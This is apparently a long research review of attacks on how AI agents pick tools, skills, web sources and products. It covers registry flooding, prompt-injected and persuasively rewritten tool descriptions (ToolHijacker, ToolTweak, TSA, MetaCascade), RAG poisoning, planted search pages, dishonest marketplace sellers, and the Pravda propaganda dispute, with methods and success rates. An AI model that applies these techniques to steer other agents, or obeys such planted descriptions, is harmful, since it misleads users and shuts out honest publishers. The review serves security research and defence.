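The wording of the queries made little difference either. In a test with 100 entries and GPT-4o, Jawad and Brunel paraphrased the queries, made them more formal, padded them to 30 or 50 words, or cut them to eight. Attack success stayed within two percentage points of the original 84.6 per cent. Domination fell most for the shortened queries, from 89.4 to 78 per cent. The flood seems to cover a whole subject, although these tests included only the ten tasks it was built for.

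### When the agent declines to choose

If every listed entry belongs to the attacker, an agent that picks any entry must pick one of the attacker's. Attack success should therefore be at least as high as domination, and it is usually higher because the agent sometimes chooses an attacker's entry from a mixed list. But an agent may decline to use any tool, which Jawad and Brunel count as a failure for the attacker.

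This explains why GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 84.8 per cent in a test with 89.4 per cent domination. The agent declined 7 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent without the attack. It chose a legitimate tool for the remaining 8.2 per cent of queries, compared with 98 per cent before the attack. GPT-4o-mini declined less often, at 3.8 per cent, up from 0.2 per cent.

If the agent declines the attacker's tool, the legitimate ones are still missing from the list, so the user's task fails unless the agent finds another way. That outcome would satisfy an attacker who wants to shut out a competitor, but not one who wants to collect data or fees. Attack success alone therefore understates the harm to honest publishers.

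An agent could also search again in different words, which these tests didn't allow. A flood that covers the whole subject would probably fill much of the second list too.

### A statistical bound on correct selection

Attack success rates describe one fixed set of attacks. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) instead estimates how often an agent still chooses correctly when an attacker's entries vary at random and adapt to the agent's choices. An earlier version of the method, ToolCert, gave lower bounds on the rate of correct selection. The current version, LLMCert-T, gives upper bounds, which the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

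Each trial begins with a user's request and a pool of 300 tools, from which the index returns ten. A language model writes five new entries, the agent chooses a tool, and the model replaces the five entries after seeing the choice. This repeats for up to ten rounds, and the trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. In the saturation test, the new entries are near-duplicates of a suitable tool. They may copy its input fields, replace letters in its name with lookalike Cyrillic ones, or add a marker such as "v2", but they have no working tool behind them.

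In the main saturation test, about 180 of 1,000 independent trials succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.20 on the true success rate at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing so few successes. The bound applies only to this way of generating entries, and a better attacker could push the true rate lower.

The drop looks so large next to the four tested models' accuracy of 0.71 to 0.77 without added entries partly because that accuracy is for a single choice, while the bound requires ten correct choices in a row. After one round, the bound in the saturation test was 0.55, compared with 0.81 for the same agent with an untouched pool. The ten-round rule can't account for most of the remaining fall, because in another test, where the added entries offered tools for a related but different task, the bound after ten rounds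 was still 0.75.

Yeon and colleagues report that the benchmark's reference tool had dropped off the list in 21 per cent of trials in the first round and 89 per cent by the tenth. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the design. Five entries can push a tool off a list of ten only if the tool would otherwise have ranked sixth or lower, and replacing them with five others doesn't change that. One published example has near-duplicates in all ten places, which five entries can't fill. The figures would make more sense if entries accumulated from round to round.

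The bound depended strongly on the number of added entries and the length of the list. It was 0.47 with one added entry per round and 0.08 with ten. On a second pool of tools, where the standard test gave a bound of 0.22, shortening the list from ten places to five lowered it to 0.08, and lengthening the list to fifteen raised it to 0.28. The size of the catalogue had little effect, with a bound of 0.24 for 100 tools and 0.21 for 500. Adding legitimate tools on other subjects does little to protect a query, because they don't compete for places on its list.

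The attacker gained little from watching the agent. When the language model revised its entries without knowing the agent's choices, the bound in the saturation test rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. This agrees with the ToolFlood results, in which the attacker never saw the agent or the index at work. Letting the agent retry once, with the rejected tool removed, helped more, raising the single-round bound from 0.55 to 0.67.

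### How far the results apply to a live marketplace

Neither team flooded a public registry. Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on 50 unseen queries for each task, but these came from the same process as the 100 they used to build it, so they were easier to anticipate than real requests. An attacker would have to guess what agents ask for, which might be easy for a common task such as sending text messages but much harder for an unusual one.

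The language models tested are also old or small. Jawad and Brunel used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and the main tests by Yeon and colleagues used open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Newer models might notice that five descriptions are suspiciously alike, or decline more often. But they couldn't choose a legitimate tool that the index had left out, so a better model offers less protection against a fully flooded list than against a persuasive description.

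The ranking formula could make a bigger difference. The main ToolFlood tests ranked entries by embedding similarity alone. The two researchers also tried six defences, including a reputation score, but a working registry may combine several signals at once. In the ClawHub formula that Saha and colleagues used, downloads add 0.51 to an average skill's score. The nearest legitimate tool in the ToolBench tests had an average similarity of about 0.53, so a flood entry with a similarity of 0.70 would lead by only 0.17 on similarity. With no downloads, it would score well below the average skill.

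If word matches were equal, each flood entry would need about 70 downloads to rank level with the legitimate ones. Under the hourly limit per skill that Silverfort found, one address could supply those downloads for all 145 entries in three days. This calculation is rough, because similarities for long skill files may differ from those for one-sentence descriptions and ClawHub has changed its formula. It suggests that flooding such a registry would take faked popularity as well as text written to match searches.

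## How does wording sway the agent's choice among listed entries?

An attacker whose entry is listed must still get the agent to choose it over the others, mainly through the wording of its description. The description can instruct the model to pick the entry, or it can make the entry sound better or more suitable than its rivals.

Instructions in a tool's description can work because of how agents present the list to the model. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which the program joins an opening instruction, the user's request, every listed name and description, and a closing instruction into a single text. Because the publishers' descriptions are in the same text as the user's request, the model may obey an order in a description as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt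 injection. Persuasive wording contains no order for the model to refuse, and the model can't ignore descriptions because it needs them to tell tools apart.

### Instructions to pick an entry

Shi and colleagues designed their attack, ToolHijacker, for an attacker who targets a type of task, such as answering questions about the weather, but can't see the users' requests, the catalogue, the length of the candidate list, the embedding model or the agent's model. The attacker also can't send test queries to the index or the agent.

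The attacker therefore builds a stand-in for the whole system. A language model invents requests and rival tools, while an embedding model and a language model under the attacker's control play the parts of the index and the agent. The attacker then looks for the entry $d$ that wins the largest share of the $m$ invented requests:

$$\max_{d}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\,d\text{ is retrieved for }q_i\text{ and then selected}\,\right]$$

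The term in the sum is 1 if the entry is selected for request $q_i$ and 0 if it isn't. Searching for a complete description is difficult because it has to succeed at both retrieval and selection, so Shi and colleagues split the description into two parts, one for each stage. In the simpler version of the attack, a language model writes the retrieval part by reading the invented requests and briefly describing a tool that would answer them all. The selection part starts as an instruction to choose this tool, and the attacker keeps revising it based on what the stand-in model picks.

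The attack transferred well from the stand-in model to others. With Llama-3.3-70B as the stand-in and GPT-4o as the real agent's model, it succeeded in 96.43 per cent of cases on MetaTool, the smaller of the two catalogues that Jawad and Brunel flooded, and the entry reached the candidate list every time.

The experiment behind that figure, like other earlier ones, showed the agent only five or six tools, according to *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026). The figure also needs a baseline, because the agent would sometimes choose even a plainly worded copy of a suitable tool.

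### Sentences that praise an entry

The Maryland team led by Saha, whose keyword triggers raised a skill's rank, tested selection separately. The attacker needs no knowledge of the agent and adds one stock sentence to a skill's description. Three of the four kinds of sentence tested try to persuade the agent: a boast about quality, a claim of frequent updates, and a claim that the skill is secure or trusted. The fourth instructs the agent to choose the skill.

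Each trial offered the agent two skills that do the same thing, the original and a copy with one added sentence. The agent ran on Hermes, an open-source framework that lets it open a skill's full text before choosing. Each model made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four added sentences and five requests per skill. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose the altered copy in 77.6 per cent of trials on average. Boasts and instructions had the strongest effects.

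With so many trials, chance can't explain the gap between 77.6 per cent and an even split. It is less certain that two equivalent skills would split the choices evenly. In the published examples, the altered copy also has "-pro" added to its name. Two skills in one list need different names, but "-pro" is itself flattering. The example scenario also lists the altered copy first, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention shuffling the order.

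Both details could matter. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that two otherwise identical tools had very different selection rates when one name ended in 1 and the other in 2, and that Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first. Some of the Maryland effect may therefore come from the name or the position. A trial with "-pro" in the name but no added sentence would show how much.

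### What a longer list does to the advantage

A result from a two-way choice looks larger than the same advantage would on a longer list. Suppose the model picks the attacker's entry $w$ times as often as each of $n$ equally suitable rivals. The entry's share of the choices is then

$$P=\frac{w}{w+n}$$

In the Maryland test, $n$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.776, so $w$ is about 3.5. The same advantage would give the entry 46 per cent of the choices against four equal rivals and 28 per cent against nine. An unaltered copy ($w = 1$) would get 20 per cent and 10 per cent.

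Sneh and colleagues took ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or validating email addresses, and for each one gave the agent a list of five working tools from a commercial marketplace. They then generated 100 requests per task and shuffled the order of the tools. Before any attack, the agent chose each tool about 20 per cent of the time on average.

The ToolTweak attacker is a legitimate publisher competing for business, and knows far more than the ToolHijacker attacker. The publisher can read every rival's entry, and has a sample of users' requests and statistics on how often agents call each tool. In each of ten rounds, a language model rewrites the tool's name and description, then receives the share of choices that went to the new version. The attacker keeps the best version. In the main tests, the same model played both attacker and agent.

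Sneh and colleagues compared this with a fixed four-sentence suffix, which they added to every target tool without tuning. The suffix contains a boast, an instruction to call the tool, and claims about endorsement, maintenance and popularity.

| Agent's model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
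| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed suffix did better on five of the six models, so the publisher's extra knowledge and ten rounds of rewriting often gave no advantage. This may be because the suffix includes a direct instruction, while the ToolTweak prompt specifies subtle bias and plausible-sounding comparisons.

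The ToolTweak figures also slightly overstate the effect because each is the best of several rounds. If the rewrites had no effect and each round were an independent sample of 100 choices at a true rate of 20 per cent, the best of ten rounds would still average about 26 per cent. Chance variation of that size could explain much of the gain on Llama, but not the results on DeepSeek or gpt-oss.

Wording sways some models far more than others. By the formula above, ToolTweak made Llama pick the target about twice as often as each rival, and DeepSeek about 18 times as often. Sneh and colleagues also tested descriptions written by one model on agents that ran another, and found that the agent's model mattered more than the attacker's. DeepSeek chose the target about 60 per cent of the time whichever model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama typically chose it 20 to 40 per cent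 of the time.

An attacker without access to requests or rival entries reached about 60 per cent in a test where one with full knowledge reached about 80. Even with reworded descriptions, agents remained reluctant to use some tools that required long, complicated inputs, which the attacker couldn't change. In a few runs, Gemini, playing the attacker, stopped trying to improve its description and copied a competitor's name instead, but the interface rejected the duplicate.

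The Attractive Metadata Attack, which Mo and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a similar loop and needs no access to the internals of the agent's model. A language model writes several versions of a tool's name and description, and the attacker scores each version by how often an agent selects the tool. The next round starts from the most promising versions. In ten simulated scenarios, the attack succeeded 81 to 95 per cent of the time.

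### Five attacks on the same tools

These headline rates come from different tools, list lengths and models, so they can't show which attack is strongest. Dai and colleagues tested four earlier attacks alongside a new one they call TSA. In each test, the attacker's tool imitates one legitimate tool, and both appear on a list of 10 or 20 tools.

ToolHijacker and the Attractive Metadata Attack are two of the earlier attacks. The third, GAPMA, rewrites a description as advertising, in this case in an authoritative style. The fourth copies the legitimate description word for word and puts it between tags that mark it as important.

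TSA starts with ten rewritten versions of the legitimate tool's description, eight of which openly urge the model to choose the tool. A stand-in agent running Llama-3.3-70B chooses among the listed tools, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revises the descriptions. The smaller model receives examples of descriptions that won and lost, along with whether the agent picked the legitimate tool, an unrelated tool or none. Another score rewards natural-sounding text, which tends to remove the crude urging. The attacker never queries the real agent, and the process takes about four and a half minutes per tool.

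The table gives attack success rates. The first two columns of figures are for lists of 10 and the next two for lists of 20, all with Llama as the agent's model. The last column averages the rates for four models that were not used to build TSA, on lists of 10. TSABench is a set of tools that Dai and colleagues collected from working MCP servers.

| Description of the attacker's tool | TSABench, 10 | MetaTool, 10 | TSABench, 20 | MetaTool, 20 | Other models |
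|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split with the original (arithmetic) | 41% | 46% | 38% | – | 44% |
| Original text with tags | 48% | 45% | 38% | 36% | 48% |
| GAPMA | 43% | 45% | 34% | 38% | 39% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 73% | 54% | 72% | 52% | 65% |
| ToolHijacker | 75% | 83% | 74% | 78% | 68% |
| TSA | 89% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 82% |

The first row is an estimate of how often the agent would choose an unaltered copy. Most of the other tools in the list of ten do unrelated jobs, so the original competes mainly with its copy. Without an attack, Llama chose the correct tool on TSABench 81.7 per cent of the time, so it should choose each of two identical descriptions about 41 per cent of the time.

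Compared with that baseline, the tags and GAPMA's advertising style had almost no effect on Llama. Most of the percentages are consistent with a sample of 141 requests, three for each of 47 tools, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The Attractive Metadata Attack's 73 and 54 per cent are also much less impressive than its original range suggests. On MetaTool, it beat an even split by only about eight points.

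TSA's result matters more because its finished text doesn't have to contain a command. The published example only calls the tool reliable and precise. Twenty people ranked descriptions by how suspicious they looked, with 6 being the least suspicious. TSA's descriptions averaged 4.00, legitimate ones 4.03, and ToolHijacker's 2.68. With so few raters, the study could have missed a modest difference between TSA's descriptions and legitimate ones, but it suggests that attackers no longer need conspicuous instructions to get a high success rate.

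Dai and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate tools that could do the job. TSA succeeded 89 per cent of the time against one such tool, 79 per cent against two and 76 per cent against three. By the formula, the agent picked the attacker's tool about 7.8, 7.6 and 9.4 times as often as each suitable rival. These similar ratios suggest that the formula is a fair approximation, and that adding good alternatives to a list weakens the attack only slowly. The attack worked slightly better with more entries from the attacker, reaching 95 per cent success with three imitations.

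When the agent saw the legitimate description together with all five attackers' versions, it chose TSA's version 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for an even split among the six. Manipulation can therefore hurt other manipulators as well as honest publishers, which gives everyone a reason to keep rewriting their descriptions.

### Getting listed and then getting chosen

In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, the attacker's tool was already on the agent's candidate list. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *MetaCascade*, counting an attack as successful only if the same entry is both retrieved from a large collection and chosen from the candidate list.

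The attacker downloads an existing skill, rewrites its name and description, and uploads it as a new one. The attacker can't see or control the index or the agent's model. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, writes eight versions of the skill that do the same job. Four supply material for the new description, and the other four act as rivals in practice contests. For each of four sample tasks, the model picks the most suitable skill three times, with the order shuffled each time. When the new description loses, the model infers what the description left out and revises it. The process takes about 33 model calls per skill and ends after three rounds, or sooner if the description wins 80 per cent of its contests.

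The prompts forbid claims that the original skill doesn't support and discourage grand words in the name. They call for a specific account of the skill's tasks, inputs, steps and results. If the checks work, the finished description contains no commands or false claims. A filter for boasts and commands would remove little from it. An honest publisher could use the same procedure to improve a listing.

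Wen and colleagues tested the MetaCascade attack on 1,540 skills from four collections, which hold about 102,000 skills in total and include one from ClawHub. They used 7,690 tasks that the attacker had not seen. For each task, the index returned five skills with their ranks and similarity scores, and GPT-5.4 chose among them. It chose the attacker's skill 75.44 per cent of the time in the Hermes framework and 73.05 per cent in OpenClaw, or 74.24 per cent overall. The best of the five other attacks they tested scored 35.53 percentage points lower. Against four defences applied one at a time, MetaCascade still succeeded 63 per cent of the time on average.

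The overall rate is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{listed})\times P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{listed})$$

For MetaCascade, that is about 0.93 × 0.80 = 0.74. The next table splits the results of all six attacks this way, using averages calculated from the published figures. Semantic+ combines the Maryland team's keyword trigger with one sentence of each of its four kinds. OpenPI is a general prompt-injection method adapted to skills. Other researchers designed DDIPE, SkillJect and Skill-Inject to do harm after an agent loads a skill.

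| Attack | Listed in the top five | Chosen | Chosen when listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIPE | 76% | 27% | 35% |
| SkillJect | 74% | 28% | 38% |
| OpenPI | 75% | 28% | 37% |
| Skill-Inject | 84% | 39% | 46% |
| Semantic+ | 90% | 37% | 41% |
| MetaCascade | 93% | 74% | 80% |

An attack can combine the retrieval and selection stages, but getting an entry listed doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose it. Semantic+ got its entries listed almost as often as MetaCascade, but the agent chose them half as often. Nearly all of MetaCascade's lead therefore comes from the selection stage.

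Within the top five, rank seems to matter less than wording, even though the agent could see each skill's rank. Without the practice contests, the attacker's skill ranked first on 49 per cent of the lists, and the agent chose it 50 per cent of the time. A version that kept the contests but dropped the eight rewritten skills ranked first on only 36 per cent of the lists, but the agent chose it 60 per cent of the time. Changing the embedding model changed how often the attacker's skill ranked first by as much as 22 percentage points, but changed its success rate by less than 7. The descriptions had not been rewritten for the new embedding models, so the small change in success rate shows that they carry over much better than keyword triggers do.

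### How often would an unaltered copy win?

The 74 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent would choose the same skill with its original description. Wen and colleagues wrote each test task to suit the skill under attack, so the agent should choose even an unaltered copy fairly often. They don't report how often it does, but their other results give a rough idea.

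The agent chose skills altered by DDIPE, SkillJect and Skill-Inject 27, 28 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively, although these attacks were not designed to make it prefer a skill. It would probably choose an unaltered copy at a rate near that range. This estimate is rough because the attacks also change the skill file, which can raise or lower its rank. If it is right, MetaCascade's wording adds roughly 35 to 47 percentage points, and the rest of its selection rate comes from uploading the copy.

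The 36-point lead was over the runner-up, Skill-Inject, an attack with a different purpose. Semantic+, which does try to win both stages, finished within the range expected of an unaltered copy.

This is much weaker than the Maryland team's own result of 77.6 per cent. List length explains some of the difference. An advantage of 3.5 to 1 over each of four rivals would win only 46 per cent of the choices, and Semantic+ won 41 per cent when it was listed. GPT-5.4 may also respond less to stock praise than the older models did, and the added keywords could have made the skill look worse. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

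Part of MetaCascade's gain comes from good description alone. Without the practice contests, agents chose the rewritten skills 50 per cent of the time, well above the estimate for an unaltered copy. The contests added 24 percentage points. Many publishers write short or vague descriptions, so an attacker may be able to win a large share of requests just by describing someone else's skill better than its author did.

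### Results on models from 2026

Much of the earlier evidence comes from models that are now old. Shi and colleagues obtained their main result on GPT-4o, with Llama-3.3-70B as the stand-in. Both models date from 2024. The six models in the ToolTweak tests are from 2024 and 2025, and most are small or inexpensive versions.

In the tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was among the best models at finding the right tool without an attack, with an accuracy of 91 to 93 per cent. But it chose TSA's imitation 92 per cent of the time on TSABench and 90 per cent on MetaTool, slightly more often than the Llama model that the attacker had practised on. A model that matches requests to descriptions more carefully may be more likely to choose a tool whose description was written to match the request.

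The newest model in that study, Qwen3.8-27B, seemed to avoid advertising language. It chose GAPMA's version only 25 per cent of the time on TSABench and 34 per cent on MetaTool, when an even split would have given about 46 per cent on each. It still chose TSA's version 75 per cent of the time on both. If newer models are learning to avoid advertising language, attackers can respond by writing more plainly.

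Besides GPT-5.4, Wen and colleagues tested the same descriptions on four other models from 2026: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Success rates on these four ranged from 60 to 86 per cent and averaged 77 per cent, slightly higher than on GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 was the most susceptible in every comparison. These models are large, but stronger ones had appeared by October 2026.

The framework running the model also affected its choice. All four models chose the attacker's skill more often in Hermes than in OpenClaw, and the gap reached 12 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one collection. Both frameworks used the same model and received the same five skills, so the way an agent presents its candidate list can change how much the wording sways it.

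## Do lists of web sources and products fall to the same methods?

An agent looking for information or goods also receives a short ranked list, but the list comes from a search engine or a shop, which ranks by more than the publisher's own text. Search engines count links from other sites, and shops can count sales and reviews. An attacker has to obtain or fake those signals as well as write a suitable description.

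The agent may also use the list differently. A shopping agent still picks one item, but an agent that answers a question may read every page on the list and combine what it finds. A false page then succeeds only if the agent uses its content in the answer despite also reading honest pages.

### Planted texts in document collections

The simplest case is a fixed collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the collection for the texts closest to the user's question and puts them in the language model's prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that Jawad and Brunel later adapted to tools. The attacker chooses a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook", then plants texts in the collection that lead the model to give that answer.

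Let $Q$ be the question, $R$ the false answer, $D$ the collection, and $E(Q;D)$ the k texts that the program retrieves from it. A planted text $P$ has to satisfy

$$P\in E(Q;\,D\cup\{P\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q;\{P\})=R$$

The retrieval condition, on the left, puts the text on the list. The generation condition, on the right, requires the model to give the false answer when it reads that text alone. Zou and colleagues reason that the model is then more likely to give the false answer when it reads the text alongside others.

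The conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore first write text that produces the false answer, then add text that moves the whole passage's embedding towards the question without preventing the false answer. ToolHijacker uses the same approach in its two-part tool description.

The attack planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 and succeeded for 97 per cent of questions on one standard test set. The attacker couldn't see the collection or send queries to the retrieval system or the model. Five other attacks each succeeded for less than 70 per cent of questions.

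Some of that success may come from flooding, since five planted texts could fill a list of five. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. An attacker doesn't have to push the honest documents out of the list if the model can be led to base its answer on the false one.

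Both attacks target questions chosen in advance, and each new question needs its own text. The attacker must also be able to get that text into the collection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, but adding text to a company's private files would normally require an insider.

### One false page among real search results

Live search is harder to study because pushing a false page up a real search engine's ranking could harm other users. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided this by running an ordinary Google search and appending one false page, written by a language model, to the top five results. Their attack success rate is the share of trials in which the harmful content reached the agent's answer. Because they added the page themselves, this rate doesn't measure how often an attacker could get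 one into the results.

The 300 test cases cover advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and prompt injection, and the user's question is innocent in every case. In the simplest set-up, where the model receives the search results for the user's question, GPT-4.1-mini produced the harmful content 90.5 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 77.8 per cent when the model could decide what to search for, and to 57.4 per cent in a "deep research" program that splits the question up and reviews its findings. Dong and colleagues report that the safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, at 4.6 per cent.

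The high rates are partly due to how the team chose the cases. It kept only those in which the false page had misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, but the model behaved safely without it. The rates therefore don't estimate how often the attack would work on everyday questions.

Further searching helped mainly when the program forced the agent to do it. The next table gives the attack success rates for GPT-4.1-mini under different search allowances.

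| Set-up | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model searches, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Model searches, must use them all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use them all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

The design makes extra searching look more useful than it might be in practice. The false page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned genuine pages. An attacker's pages would turn up in the later searches too if they covered every aspect of the subject.

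Prompt injection had a lower average success rate than the other harms, while misinformation had the highest. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it never followed an injected instruction but was misled by other kinds of false page. Similarly, in the tests of tool descriptions, plain, relevant text could work at least as well as commands.

A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little. A separate filter, also running on GPT-4.1-mini, caught 44.2 per cent of the false pages and cut the attack's success rate by roughly half. The same model could therefore recognise many of these pages when asked to check them, but didn't do so while answering. The team hadn't tried to make the pages look trustworthy, so a more careful attacker would probably get more of them past the filter.

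Low-quality pages reach search results without any attack. Dong and colleagues classed 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary queries (4.3 per cent) as coming from content farms or similar sites. If such pages were spread evenly, about one in five lists of five results would contain at least one. In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, turning on search changed a model's yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

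### Rewritten and dishonest product descriptions

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displays eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent looks at the page and buys one product. To test manipulation, the team showed a second model the page and each product's share of purchases, then asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 purchases with the new description.

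The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other six, the share rose by between 9 and 23.6 points.

These gains are small compared with those of the ToolTweak attack on tool descriptions. The shop's seller had one attempt instead of ten and couldn't make things up. A new description also leaves a product's price, rating and review count unchanged, so wording may matter less when the agent has other facts to compare. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributes.

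Dishonest sellers have more options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or prompt injections.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the stronger injection raised Gemini's average number of payments to the dishonest restaurant to 1.6 out of 3. The injections often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to that restaurant, and fake awards and reviews also swayed the two smaller models.

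The better models' resistance is encouraging, but it may not hold against more carefully written text. The texts tested in this market were crude, with slogans in capital letters and a supposed emergency override. None was as carefully written as TSA's natural-sounding tool descriptions, which GPT-5 rarely resisted.

### Positions, badges and first offers

Some choices that look manipulated come from the model's own bias. Allouah and colleagues measured this by randomly changing each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. They fitted a model in which product $j$ has a score $U_j$ and wins a share

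$$P_j=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

This extends the share formula used above for tools to products, with $e^{U_j}$ as each product's weight. If the page listed eight identical products, an unbiased agent would choose the one in each position 12.5 per cent of the time. The shares below follow from the published estimates.

| Agent's model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
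|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The position bias persisted when the models received a plain ranked list without images, so the page layout doesn't explain it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The favoured position also changed between versions of the same model. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. A seller who pays for the best position might find that it is no longer the best after a model update.

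An "Overall Pick" badge would also raise a product's share from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" badge would lower it to 8 or 9 per cent. The shop awards these badges, so its operator can produce the largest effect in this comparison, but an ordinary seller cannot.

Sellers might be able to fake reviews instead. The team estimates that doubling a product's review count would let its seller charge 17 to 37 per cent more without these agents buying it less often. The formula uses the logarithm of the review count, as ClawHub's did with downloads, so each fake review again helps a new product most.

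Bansal and colleagues found that the stronger models had hardly any bias towards a position in search results, including GPT-4.1, which had a strong position bias in the mock shop. Their test used three identical businesses instead of eight products, and the agents exchanged messages with businesses before paying. At that later stage, the agents were biased towards the first offer they received. They accepted it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers, but in the contractor market it accepted the first 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent.

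A business could exploit this by replying faster than its rivals. It wouldn't have to lie or change its rank, so checking its description would reveal nothing wrong. The fix would have to change the agent or the market, for example by making the agent wait for several offers before it pays.

These agents did worse with longer lists. Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare, the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus the prices paid. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. In the SafeSearch tests, by contrast, more results lowered the attack success rate, because honest pages diluted the single false one. A longer list can help an agent that reads every result in a way it can't help one that contacts a few businesses and takes the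 first offer.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish more than three million articles of Russian propaganda a year in dozens of languages. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for machines, a tactic they call LLM grooming. The articles could reach a chatbot through its search results or its training data.

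Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), they reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the researchers asked each chatbot about 15 false stories in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone with bad intentions would. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to the network's stories.

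*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) disputes the conclusion. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Its own audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. The network was cited in 34 answers, but only four of them cited it to support the claim.

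All 34 citations came from ten narrowly worded prompts. The other three prompts, about widely debunked claims, produced none in 96 answers. The study attributes this difference to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. Because the study used only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times, the 5 per cent figure depends heavily on which claims the researchers picked.

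The two audits' results are closer on citations than on repeated claims. NewsGuard found links to the network in 12 per cent of answers, and the critics found citations in 11 per cent of answers to narrow prompts (34 of 320).

A data void doesn't rule out manipulation. Subjects without good sources are the easiest to flood with planted pages, because those pages have no close competitors, and a publisher who invents an event will have the only pages about it. The critics note that someone may create a void artificially, and Lawfare describes both accidental and deliberate cases. The critics' evidence does count against the stronger claim that the network has changed chatbots' answers on subjects with good coverage.

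Measurements from 2026 depend just as much on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press ignores. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of those answers, and Mistral in 48 per cent. By contrast, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network for only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

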